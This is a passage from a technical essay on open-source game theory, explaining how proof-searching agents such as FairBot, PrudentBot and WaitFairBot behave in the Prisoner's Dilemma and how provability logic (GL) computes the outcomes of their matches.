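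IncBot, the opponent that exploits this agent, cooperates exactly if PA is inconsistent, so it defects against everyone. The statement that IncBot cooperates is □⊥, which is the agent's added axiom. An ordinary FairBot is safe against IncBot because its axioms neither prove nor refute □⊥, so it finds no proof that IncBot cooperates, and it defects.

A system can prove something false without contradicting itself. The sentence □⊥ means that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. The unsound system proves this sentence, and it also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code such a proof. These theorems don't contradict each other, because the system doesn't prove of any particular number that it does code such a proof. Logicians call a system with this defect ω-inconsistent.

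FairBot's safety therefore requires more than consistency, though it may not require full soundness. Levine assumes only that PA proves nothing false about the outputs of the programs in question. Vladimir Slepnev's post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* concerns a similar assumption about whether programs halt, and one of its commenters works out the exact condition. If the system proves that a program halts, the program must really halt. A system can meet this condition and still be wrong about more complicated statements.

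An inconsistent system would be worse than an unsound one. It proves that every opponent cooperates, so a FairBot using it would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot.

### Which mistake does the default allow?

FairBot and CUPOD make the same move if PA proves that the opponent cooperates or proves that it defects. They differ only when PA proves neither, which means the opponent's move is independent of PA. FairBot then defects by default, and CUPOD cooperates.

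| Opponent | Opponent plays | FairBot plays | CUPOD plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D |
| ConBot | C | D | C |
| IncBot | D | D | C |

FairBot is wrong about ConBot, and CUPOD is wrong about IncBot. If PA is sound, each agent can be wrong only when it takes its default action, so FairBot is never exploited and CUPOD never exploits its opponent.

FairBot's mistake against ConBot lowers only ConBot's payoff, but in other matches, defecting when it finds no proof also lowers FairBot's own. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents called WaitFairBot, the simplest of which cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Since PA is consistent, this agent acts on the same kind of proof as FairBot. But a proof in PA that WaitFairBot cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do, so FairBot finds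 no such proof and defects. Because PA is sound, it then has no proof that FairBot cooperates, so WaitFairBot defects too. Each gets 1, whereas two FairBots would have gotten 2 each.

A designer can write a formula that gives FairBot a third branch, for use when PA proves neither that the opponent cooperates nor that it defects, but that branch still has to choose C or D. Choosing D gives FairBot's original rule, and choosing C gives CUPOD's. A rule that treated some of these opponents differently from others would need other information about them, since the lack of a proof is the same for ConBot as for IncBot.

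### Programs that halt leave nothing open

None of this can happen in a match between two programs that halt. Suppose program X reads the source code of program Y, runs for N steps and returns C. Each state of the run follows from the one before it by a fixed rule, and PA can check every step by elementary arithmetic, so a full record of the run forms the core of a PA proof that X(Y) = C. If X returns D, the same method proves X(Y) = D. In *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, Slepnev uses the fact that if a program halts, PA has a "long and boring" proof that it does. A commenter adds that the proof doesn't need induction.

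The outcome of a match between halting programs is thus never independent of PA. In the program games of Howard and Tennenholtz, where every program must halt, nobody could submit ConBot. The obvious program for ConBot searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and defects if it finds one. Since there is no such proof, the program runs forever and never returns C. If a programmer replaced the search with code that halts and returns C, PA could prove that it returns C, and a FairBot with no limit on proof length would cooperate with it.

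A FairBot without such a limit has the same problem as ConBot when run as a program, because it searches forever if no proof exists. This explains the asymmetry in what PA can prove. When FairBot cooperates, its run ends and PA can verify it step by step, but when FairBot defects, the run never ends. Treating FairBot as a formula makes its defection a fact about numbers, but a tournament would need some other rule. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?*, a post about agents that share FairBot's properties, suggests leaving the case undefined and letting the tournament software pick either move.

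FairBot_k searches only for proofs of up to k symbols, so it has finitely many strings to check and returns D against DefectBot. PA can prove this by checking each string and confirming that none is a proof that DefectBot cooperates. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the check rules out only proofs of up to k symbols and so doesn't prove Con(PA). Writing out the check may take far more than k symbols, so an opponent with the same limit may be unable to find this proof.

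Halting also limits the damage that a false axiom can do. Suppose a halting opponent defects against a FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent". PA proves that the opponent defects, so the larger system, which contains PA, proves it too. The larger system is consistent, so it can't also prove that the opponent cooperates, and FairBot therefore defects. Only an opponent that doesn't halt, or one that exists only as a formula, can exploit this FairBot.

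General claims can be independent even if every program they mention halts. One example is "for every k, FairBot_k defects against DefectBot". PA proves this for each particular budget k by a finite check, but the general claim is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA does not prove it. The equivalence holds because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and a FairBot_k with a large enough budget would find that proof and cooperate.

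Claims about all opponents raise a similar problem. PA can't prove that FairBot, with no limit on proof length, is unexploitable, because that would require proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which PA can't do. The discussion of *Is there only one FairBot?* includes an agent that even PA+1 can't prove unexploitable. If q is the statement that the opponent cooperates, this agent cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves q, written □□q. If PA is sound, the agent is unexploitable, because □□q implies □q and □q implies q. But its defection against DefectBot is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA+1, and PA+1 can't prove its own consistency.

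## Why do some agents need stronger axioms than others?

When FairBot plays CooperateBot, both cooperate and FairBot gets 2. It would get 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent does. To get the extra point and still cooperate with FairBots, an agent has to tell the two opponents apart. The standard way to do this relies on a fact about FairBot that PA can't prove, so the agent needs another axiom.

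### The case against cooperating with CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues treat FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a fault, using the example of a cold. Suppose you have one and would prefer to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus could "choose" to mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but cold viruses almost never do this. The payoffs make this a Prisoner's Dilemma between you and the virus, with the virus in the role of CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean going out and infecting your friends to repay the virus for not making you sicker.

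They admit that the example is facetious, but agents in the real world aren't labelled, and almost anything could count as a CooperateBot under a loose enough description. LaVictoire, a co-author, wrote in a post announcing the paper that an agent shouldn't be "making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on them".

There are two exceptions. A virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly would not be a CooperateBot, and might be worth negotiating with. And if you cared about viruses as much as about your friends, you might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, but then the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second exception probably explains much of the unease about exploiting a trusting opponent. People imagine an opponent whose welfare matters, but the payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about already. LaVictoire,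 Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) concede in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that one might call FairBot's behaviour "no great fault", then give the same argument against it.

### PrudentBot

Their replacement for FairBot is PrudentBot:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
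```

The cooperation test on the first line is the same one FairBot uses. The DefectBot test is new and screens out opponents that cooperate with everyone, because they would cooperate even with DefectBot.

PrudentBot, like FairBot, is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does. The DefectBot test can only turn cooperation into defection, so it adds no risk of exploitation. Even if a designer put a false axiom into that test, PrudentBot would at worst cooperate with an opponent it could have exploited, and get 2 instead of 3.

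### Why the DefectBot test uses PA+1

Suppose the opponent is FairBot. To pass the DefectBot test, some proof must show that FairBot defects against DefectBot. As explained earlier, PA proves that this statement is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA can't prove the statement itself, but it does prove the conditional version:

Con(PA) → FairBot defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it needs only one more step to conclude that FairBot defects.

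In general, PA+1 proves a sentence s exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → s. This lets us write PrudentBot's rule using provability in PA alone:

PrudentBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) ∧ □(Con(PA) → X defects against DefectBot).

The rewriting matters because FairBot searches only for PA proofs and has to prove that PrudentBot will cooperate. To do this, it only needs to prove that a PA+1 proof exists, which PA can do even though it can't prove Con(PA).

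### How PrudentBot's matches turn out

**Against FairBot**, both agents cooperate. Let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". PA proves each of these lines:

1. B ↔ □A. This is FairBot's definition.
2. A ↔ □B ∧ □(Con(PA) → FairBot defects against DefectBot). This is PrudentBot's definition.
3. □(Con(PA) → FairBot defects against DefectBot). PA proves the sentence inside the box, so this follows by necessitation.
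4. A ↔ □B, from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. Lines 1 and 4 are the two conditions that hold between two FairBots, so the same argument from Löb's theorem applies.

When PrudentBot plays another PrudentBot, the outcome depends on how PrudentBot treats DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PrudentBot's cooperation test could succeed against DefectBot only if PA were inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot thus passes its own DefectBot test, and PA can prove that it does. Let p be "PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot". Because PA can prove that the DefectBot test is passed, it also proves p ↔ □p, and by Löb's theorem it proves p.

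Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot defects and gets 3. The cooperation test succeeds, but the DefectBot test also requires PA+1 to prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA+1 could prove this only if it were inconsistent. If PA is sound, PA+1 is consistent and the test fails.

LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of the agents they define, some PA+n settles what both will do. The levels required for these matches are:

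| Agent and opponent | Agent plays | Weakest system that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | D | PA+2 |

PA proves every cooperation in the table but none of the defections, because each defection depends on a failed search. For example, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because a search in PA+1 fails. Proving that this search fails requires the consistency of PA+1, which is an axiom only in PA+2 and stronger systems.

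### What happens if both tests use the same axioms?

Write PrudentBot(m, n) for a version that runs the cooperation test in PA+m and the DefectBot test in PA+n. The original is PrudentBot(0, 1).

PrudentBot(0, 0), which runs both tests in PA, can't cooperate with FairBot. FairBot fails its DefectBot test because passing would require a PA proof of Con(PA), so PrudentBot(0, 0) defects. FairBot then can't find a proof that PrudentBot(0, 0) cooperates, so it defects too. Two copies of PrudentBot(0, 0) also defect against each other, because PA can't prove that either of them defects against DefectBot. The agent remains unexploitable and still exploits CooperateBot, but it loses the cooperation that made FairBot interesting. It can still cooperate with a program that recognises DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everyone else, because PA can verify a comparison of texts.

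Strengthening both tests equally doesn't solve the problem. PrudentBot(1, 1) cooperates with FairBot, because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. But PrudentBot(1, 1) defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so two copies of PrudentBot(1, 1) defect against each other.

The same reasoning covers every version. PrudentBot(m, n) defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+m is consistent, so an opponent's DefectBot test has to use a system stronger than PA+m to verify it. PrudentBot(m, n) and PrudentBot(m′, n′) therefore cooperate exactly when n is greater than m′ and n′ is greater than m. For example:

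| Pair | Outcome |
|---|---|
| PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(0, 100) | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot(0, 100) and PrudentBot(99, 1000) | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2) | both defect |

The agents in the last pair fail to cooperate with each other, which is awkward because each cooperates with copies of itself. FairBots don't have this problem, since one that uses PA and one that uses PA+1 cooperate with each other.

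The original PrudentBot also defects against some safe opponents. *Is there only one FairBot?* gives the example of the agent, described earlier, that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent cooperates. PA+1 can't prove that this agent defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot's DefectBot test fails and both agents defect. FairBot cooperates with this agent, and PrudentBot(0, 2) would too.

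A designer should keep the cooperation test in PA and run the DefectBot test in a much stronger system. Barasz and colleagues point out that using a higher PA+n in the DefectBot test gives the agent more possible partners without making it less safe. Strengthening the cooperation test, however, makes it harder for other agents to verify that the agent defects against DefectBot.

### Could an agent manage without the DefectBot test?

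PrudentBot checks how its opponent would act toward a third program that isn't in the game. Barasz and colleagues expected to find a neater agent without this check, but proved that none exists among modal agents that consider only how the opponent treats them. Any such agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Let X be an agent of this kind. A formula φ fixes its move, and the only thing φ depends on is what PA can prove about the sentence "the opponent cooperates with X". The proof goes as follows:

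1. Suppose X and FairBot cooperate. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X does, so PA has such a proof.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone.
4. In both matches, then, φ applies to a sentence that PA proves. PA also proves that any two such sentences are equivalent, so φ gives the same result for both, and X cooperates with CooperateBot.

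The theorem doesn't cover agents that read their opponent's source text. A version of FairBot could defect whenever its opponent's code exactly matches CooperateBot's, but a single added comment would defeat this check, just as it defeats CliqueBot's.

The DefectBot test also misses some opponents that could be exploited. JustBot, from the same paper, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else would exploit JustBot. PrudentBot can't exploit JustBot, because PA proves that JustBot and FairBot act alike against every opponent, and a modal agent must treat two such agents the same way.

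### What exploiting CooperateBot can cost

A better reason than sympathy to cooperate with CooperateBot is that other programs may base their moves on how an agent treats it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes TitForTatBot, which simulates its opponent's play against CooperateBot and makes the same move. FairBot_k and TitForTatBot cooperate with each other, but when a PrudentBot with a proof budget plays TitForTatBot, both defect. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot gets one point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and one point less against each TitForTatBot. If PrudentBot and FairBot do equally well against everyone else, PrudentBot scores higher overall only where CooperateBots outnumber TitForTatBots.

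A commenter on LaVictoire's post extended this to a series of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot and every program above level 0 defect against each other. An agent can get mutual cooperation at all the higher levels, but only by giving up a point at some lower one, because it has to cooperate either with CooperateBot, which it could have exploited, or with a level that defects against it.

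Defenders of PrudentBot can reply that CooperateBots occur in nature and these ladders don't. TrollBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and so rewards the opposite of prudence. Barasz and colleagues wouldn't expect to meet one in practice either. But they also state, without giving a proof, that whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can be the best choice against every opponent, and Arbital's *Modal combat* goes too far in claiming that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot.

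The online post *My solution, which assumes computation is expensive* argues for defecting against programs that exploit CooperateBot. CooperateBots lose to so many other programs that they should be rare, so an agent loses little by not exploiting them. The rule lets agents coordinate with little computation because it needs only one prediction about the opponent, but a program that cooperates only with CooperateBot could exploit it.

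However, CooperateBots may not be that rare when FairBots are around to cooperate with them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* simulated populations in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. CooperateBot was present at the end of 962 of 1,000 runs, although the eight programs didn't include PrudentBot.

Critch and colleagues suggested studying populations that include PrudentBot and deducting points for its additional proof search. For example, suppose each search loses a program 0.1 points, so that FairBot loses 0.1 and PrudentBot 0.2, in a population of 85% FairBot, 10% CooperateBot and 5% PrudentBot. All three then average exactly 1.9 points, while a DefectBot would average 1.2, so none of these four programs would do better than the current mix. PrudentBot gains just enough by exploiting CooperateBot to offset the deduction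 for the extra search that detects it.

### WaitFairBot and the limits of adding axioms

If PA+1 allows cooperation that PA doesn't, a designer might hope that some PA+n is strong enough for every reasonable opponent. The WaitFairBot family shows that none is. For each level K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if and only if two conditions hold:

- PA+K is consistent.
- PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot_K.

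FairBot and WaitFairBot_0, which is the WaitFairBot described earlier, defect against each other. For every K, including 0, any proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates is also a proof that PA+K is consistent, so neither PA+K nor any weaker system in the sequence can prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates.

A FairBot that searches in PA+n therefore defects against WaitFairBot_K whenever n is K or less. If n is greater than K, PA+n proves the consistency condition. Each agent then cooperates if there is a proof that the other will, as in the usual case, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem. Moving from PA+n to PA+(n+1) lets FairBot reach mutual cooperation with exactly one more WaitFairBot, but it still defects against infinitely many others.

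More elaborate modal agents do no better. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof, which calculates the outcome world by world in a model of provability. If PA+K were inconsistent, WaitFairBot_K would defect against everyone, just like DefectBot. A modal agent's formula is finite, so it reaches only finitely many levels. When K is beyond all of them, the agent can't rule out that WaitFairBot_K is a defector, and it defects as it would against DefectBot. CooperateBot achieves mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot, but only because it also cooperates with DefectBot.

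Unlike TowerBot, whose cooperation no PA+n can prove, each WaitFairBot is within reach of a system one level higher. But climbing has a price. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 is consistent, so the original PrudentBot can't verify that it does, and the two defect against each other:

| Opponent | FairBot using PA | FairBot using PA+1 | FairBot using PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
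| WaitFairBot_0 | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| WaitFairBot_1 | both defect | both defect | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | both cooperate | both defect | both defect |

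## Can anyone compute how such agents will act?

No program can calculate FairBot's move against every opponent, and no program that always halts can make the same move as every opponent. But if both players are modal agents, a short calculation gives the outcome of their match and the weakest PA+n that proves it.

### FairBot and the halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to read the text of any machine and correctly answer, in finite time, whether the machine ever stops. If a program H could do this, someone could build a machine that H would be wrong about. The machine would run H on the machine's own text, then stop if H answers "runs forever" and run forever if H answers "stops".

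A program that computed FairBot's moves would solve the halting problem. For any machine M, consider this opponent:

```
HaltBot_M(X):
    run M
    return C
```

If M stops, HaltBot_M returns C, and the record of its run gives a PA proof that it does. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. If M never stops, HaltBot_M never returns C. PA is sound, so it doesn't prove that HaltBot_M returns C, and FairBot defects. FairBot therefore cooperates with HaltBot_M exactly when M stops, and anyone who could compute FairBot's move could find out whether M stops. (As with any uncomputable problem, the impossibility concerns the whole family of matches and not a single one.)

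A search through all proofs eventually finds every case in which FairBot cooperates, so that half of the problem is computable. But the search can never stop and conclude that FairBot defects. Arbital avoids this problem by giving the players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program stops. FairBot needs to consult it only once, to learn whether its own search for a proof ever ends.

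Stronger axioms don't help either. Suppose some sound system that extends PA, with axioms a machine can recognise, could prove which move FairBot makes against each HaltBot_M. A program could then search that system's proofs until it found either "FairBot cooperates" or "FairBot defects", which would again solve the halting problem. So for every such system there is a machine M for which FairBot defects against HaltBot_M but the system can't prove it.

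The hard cases all involve opponents that might run forever. If an opponent always halts, one can compute FairBot's move by running the opponent on FairBot's source code and copying the result, since PA proves that result. But no program can determine in general which opponents always halt, and FairBot itself does not always halt.

### Opponents that do the opposite

A designer might give up on FairBot and want only a program that always halts and always matches its opponent, so that it cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. That is impossible too. Let P be any program that always halts, and consider this opponent:

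```
OppositeBot_P(X):
    run P on the source code of OppositeBot_P
    if P returned C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

OppositeBot_P halts because P does, and it always makes the move that P doesn't make. If P cooperates, OppositeBot_P exploits it, and if P defects, P has defected against a cooperator. Every program that always halts must therefore make at least one of these two mistakes, whether or not it uses proofs. FairBot can defect against a cooperator, and CUPOD can be exploited.

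SimBot, which simulates its opponent and copies the move, avoids both mistakes only because it and its OppositeBot simulate each other forever. FairBot with no limit on proof length also avoids them by never halting. A proof that its OppositeBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate and OppositeBot defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If PA is sound, no such proof exists and the search never ends.

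In the Prisoner's Dilemma, P loses nothing by defecting against OppositeBot_P, since it gets 3. But the economists who first studied games between machines were interested in games in general, where a wrong prediction can greatly reduce a player's payoff. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, thought a rational player should be able to deal with opponents who reason differently from itself and exploit their mistakes.

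Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, examined whether a machine that reads its opponent's description can always make the best reply to the opponent's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma DefectBot does so trivially, because defecting is the best reply to either move. But consider his example of a game in which Row has no dominant action, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
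|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Row's best reply to a is a, and its best reply to b is c. Column can submit a machine that runs Row's machine, plays b if Row plays a, and plays a if Row plays anything else. Row then never makes the best reply. If Row's machine runs forever, so does Column's, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action, here b. Row then gets 0, when c would have given it 2.

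A different default can make a perfect player possible. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They get 2 and 1 if both play a, 1 and 2 if both play b, and nothing otherwise. If both defaults are b, a machine that simulates its opponent and copies the result always makes the best reply. When the simulation never ends, neither machine halts, so both players get the default b, which is the best reply to b. The same method works in any two-player game in which the pair of default actions is a Nash equilibrium. No real tournament could reliably assign these defaults, because the referee would have to know that neither machine would ever halt.

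Rubinstein credits many of these ideas to Binmore and to the economist Luca Anderlini. In 1990, Anderlini proved that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) always plays the right strategy given its opponent's choice. This holds even if the opponents are limited to machines that optimise. But Canning showed in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) that an algorithm can act rationally if it plays only games from a natural class of solvable ones and meets only opponents that use rational algorithms. Many other restrictions on games and opponents also work, but no single algorithm is rational under all of them.

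Rubinstein doubted that such impossibility results explain much about actual limits on rationality, and thought that shortages of time and memory cause more interesting problems. But Canning's approach of restricting the opponents is very useful for proof-searching agents.

### Provability logic

The restriction that works for proof-searching agents is to let them depend on each other only through statements about provability. The logic of such statements is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain variables that stand for sentences, the usual connectives, and □, which we read as "PA proves". Its axioms are the ordinary laws of propositional logic together with two laws about □:

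- □(a → b) → (□a → □b), the distribution condition from the proof of Löb's theorem.
- □(□a → a) → □a, which is Löb's theorem written as a formula.

It also has the rule of necessitation, from the same proof.

GL captures everything that PA can prove in this vocabulary. If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the variables with sentences of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the converse also holds, so if PA proves all of those sentences, GL proves the formula. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a proof of Solovay's theorem that the Lean software has checked.

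Unlike provability in PA, provability in GL is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether GL proves a given formula. The tradeoff is that GL has no quantifiers, so it can express "PA proves that X cooperates with Y" but not "X cooperates with every opponent".

Barasz and colleagues use GL to define modal agents exactly. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". An agent X is modal if there is a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

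X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Every mention of Z's behaviour in φ must lie inside a □. An agent X has rank 0 if it considers only how Z treats X. An agent that also considers how Z treats third parties has a higher rank than any of those third parties, so two agents cannot each use the other as a test case.

| Agent | Cooperates with Z if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ (a trivial truth, such as 0 = 0) | 0 |
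| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □Z(FairBot) | 0 |
| CUPOD | ¬□¬Z(CUPOD) | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)) | 1 |
| TrollBot | □Z(DefectBot) | 1 |
| JustBot | □Z(FairBot) | 1 |

An agent may also mention its own action inside a □, as Payor's agent does. Barasz and colleagues prove that allowing this adds no new agents, because one can always rewrite the formula without mentioning the agent's own action.

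### Why the boxes give exactly one outcome

Without the boxes, a pair of rules may be consistent with several outcomes or with none. If both players follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates", they could both cooperate or both defect. If one player follows that rule and the other follows "cooperate if and only if the opponent defects", no outcome is consistent with both rules. An earlier method by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge looked for outcomes consistent with rules of this kind, and Barasz and colleagues object that it often finds several or none.

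Now suppose that two modal agents X and Y play each other, and let p be X(Y). X's formula describes p in terms of what PA proves about Y's move, and Y's formula describes Y's move in terms of what PA proves about p. Substituting the second into the first gives an equivalence with p on the left and a formula about p on the right, in which every p is inside a □. (Third parties add further formulas of the same kind.) According to the fixed-point theorem for GL, such an equivalence always has a solution that doesn't mention p, and PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. For example:

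| Equivalence | Solution | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | FairBot against itself |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | an agent that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects, against itself |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates, against itself |

Gödel used the last equivalence to prove his first incompleteness theorem. Its solution is Con(PA), which is true, so two agents of that kind cooperate, although PA can't prove that they do.

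The outcome of a match between modal agents therefore depends only on their formulas.

### Calculating the outcome world by world

One can find the solution by filling in a table, without writing any proofs. Its rows are "worlds", numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each sentence is true or false at each world. The ordinary connectives work as usual within a row, and □p is true at a world if p is true at all *lower* worlds.

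World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement that begins with □ is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. World 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, at world n every system below PA+n is consistent and PA+n is not. If PA is sound, all of these systems are really consistent, so no single row describes the actual numbers. The true outcome is the value on which a column settles.

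The table also shows why there is exactly one outcome. Every mention of the other player is inside a □, so the rows already filled in determine each player's move at world n.

FairBot against DefectBot gives the simplest example:

| World | DefectBot plays | □(DefectBot cooperates) | FairBot plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | true | C |
| 1 | D | false | D |
| 2 | D | false | D |

Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at world 0 because an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot defects at every world from 1 on, so its actual action is to defect.

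Computing PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot takes one more step. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PrudentBot's cooperation test succeeds at every world, and its action depends only on its DefectBot test. Let t be the sentence "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". The DefectBot test succeeds if □t is true.

| World | □⊥ | t | □t | PrudentBot plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
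| 0 | true | true | true | C |
| 1 | false | false | true | C |
| 2 | false | false | false | D |
| 3 | false | false | false | D |

The sentence t is true at world 0 only because PA is inconsistent there. At world 1, t is false, but □t is still true because its truth there depends only on world 0. PrudentBot first defects at world 2 and defects at every later world.

PA+n proves a sentence of this kind if and only if the sentence is true at world n and at every later world. So if a move settles at world n, PA+n is the weakest system that proves it. FairBot's defection settles at world 1 and needs PA+1, while PrudentBot's settles at world 2 and needs PA+2. The earlier, purely arithmetical arguments gave the same levels.

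Two FairBots cooperate at world 0, where every box is true. If they cooperate at every world below n, both boxes are true at n, so they cooperate there as well. They therefore cooperate at every world, and PA proves it. Löb's theorem itself has become an ordinary induction: if □p → p is true at every world, then p is true at world 0, hence at world 1, and so on. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* treats Payor's version of FairBot in the same style and likens the method to using truth tables. (Kripke frames, named after the logician Saul Kripke, are arrangements of worlds in general. Those for GL may branch, but a single chain is enough for sentences without variables.)

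In those examples, either one player never changes its move or both play alike. For a less regular match, take the agent from the last line of the equivalences above, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It is the closest a modal agent can come to OppositeBot. Against FairBot, the moves are:

| World | The agent plays | FairBot plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C |
| 1 | D | D |
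| 2 | C | D |
| 3 | C | D |

At world 0 all boxes are true, so FairBot cooperates and the other agent defects. At world 1 the agent still defects because FairBot cooperates at world 0, the only lower world, while FairBot defects because the agent does not cooperate at world 0. FairBot's defection at world 1 makes the agent cooperate from world 2 on. Arbital uses this match as its worked example but mistakenly calls the sentence for the agent's cooperation false. That sentence is true, since it is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, the consistency of PA+1. FairBot does defect, as Arbital concludes, so FairBot exploits the agent.

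### Knowing when to stop

Every column eventually stops changing, so the calculation always ends. Once □p is false at some world, it stays false in every later row, because p still fails at the same lower world. Each boxed statement can therefore change at most once, from true to false. If none of them changes from one row to the next, all later rows will be the same, so the calculation can stop. A match whose formulas contain m different boxed statements can have at most m + 1 different rows.

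*A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding GL formulas in general is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The known methods for such problems can take exponential time. A match between two given modal agents is easier to compute, because no variables remain once the fixed point is in place. The primer reports that Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, wrote a program that computes what two modal agents do against each other. It was fast enough for the group to check the examples in their paper with it.

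A. M. Berns has since translated the theory of modal agents into Lean, in the 2026 library *Formalized agent foundations*. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Berns's version still puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it doesn't measure proof lengths and has no evaluator to run the agents. It checks theorems about modal agents, while Barasz and Herreshoff's program computes their moves.

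This is consistent with the negative results. The program that calculates matches always halts, so OppositeBot could defeat it by running it and reversing the answer, but OppositeBot is not a modal agent. A modal agent can only react to what PA *proves* about its opponent, which isn't enough to guarantee the opposite move. HaltBot_M doesn't create a contradiction either. Its move depends on M, and GL has no formula for an arbitrary machine, so nobody can decide whether M halts by putting HaltBot_M into the table.

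### What the framework leaves out

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is not a modal agent. If we add a comment to CliqueBot's source code without changing the text it looks for, PA proves that the new program treats every opponent as the original does. A modal agent would have to treat these two programs alike, but CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the commented version.

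The class of modal agents also excludes agents that simulate their opponents. TitForTatBot makes the move its opponent would make against CooperateBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot at every world, including world 0. No modal agent can do this, because all boxed statements are true at world 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against everyone.

GL's lack of quantifiers excludes another natural design, an agent that cooperates with Y if some system proves that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable. The second condition is a claim about all of Y's possible opponents, which GL can't express. Barasz and colleagues would like to study such agents and list them as an open problem, along with agents that reason with probabilities.

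### Why there is no best modal agent

Calculating every match doesn't tell a designer which agent to submit. If any program is allowed, none does best against every opponent, because for any candidate X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. That opponent has to recognise X's text, so this argument doesn't rule out a best agent when every agent must be modal.

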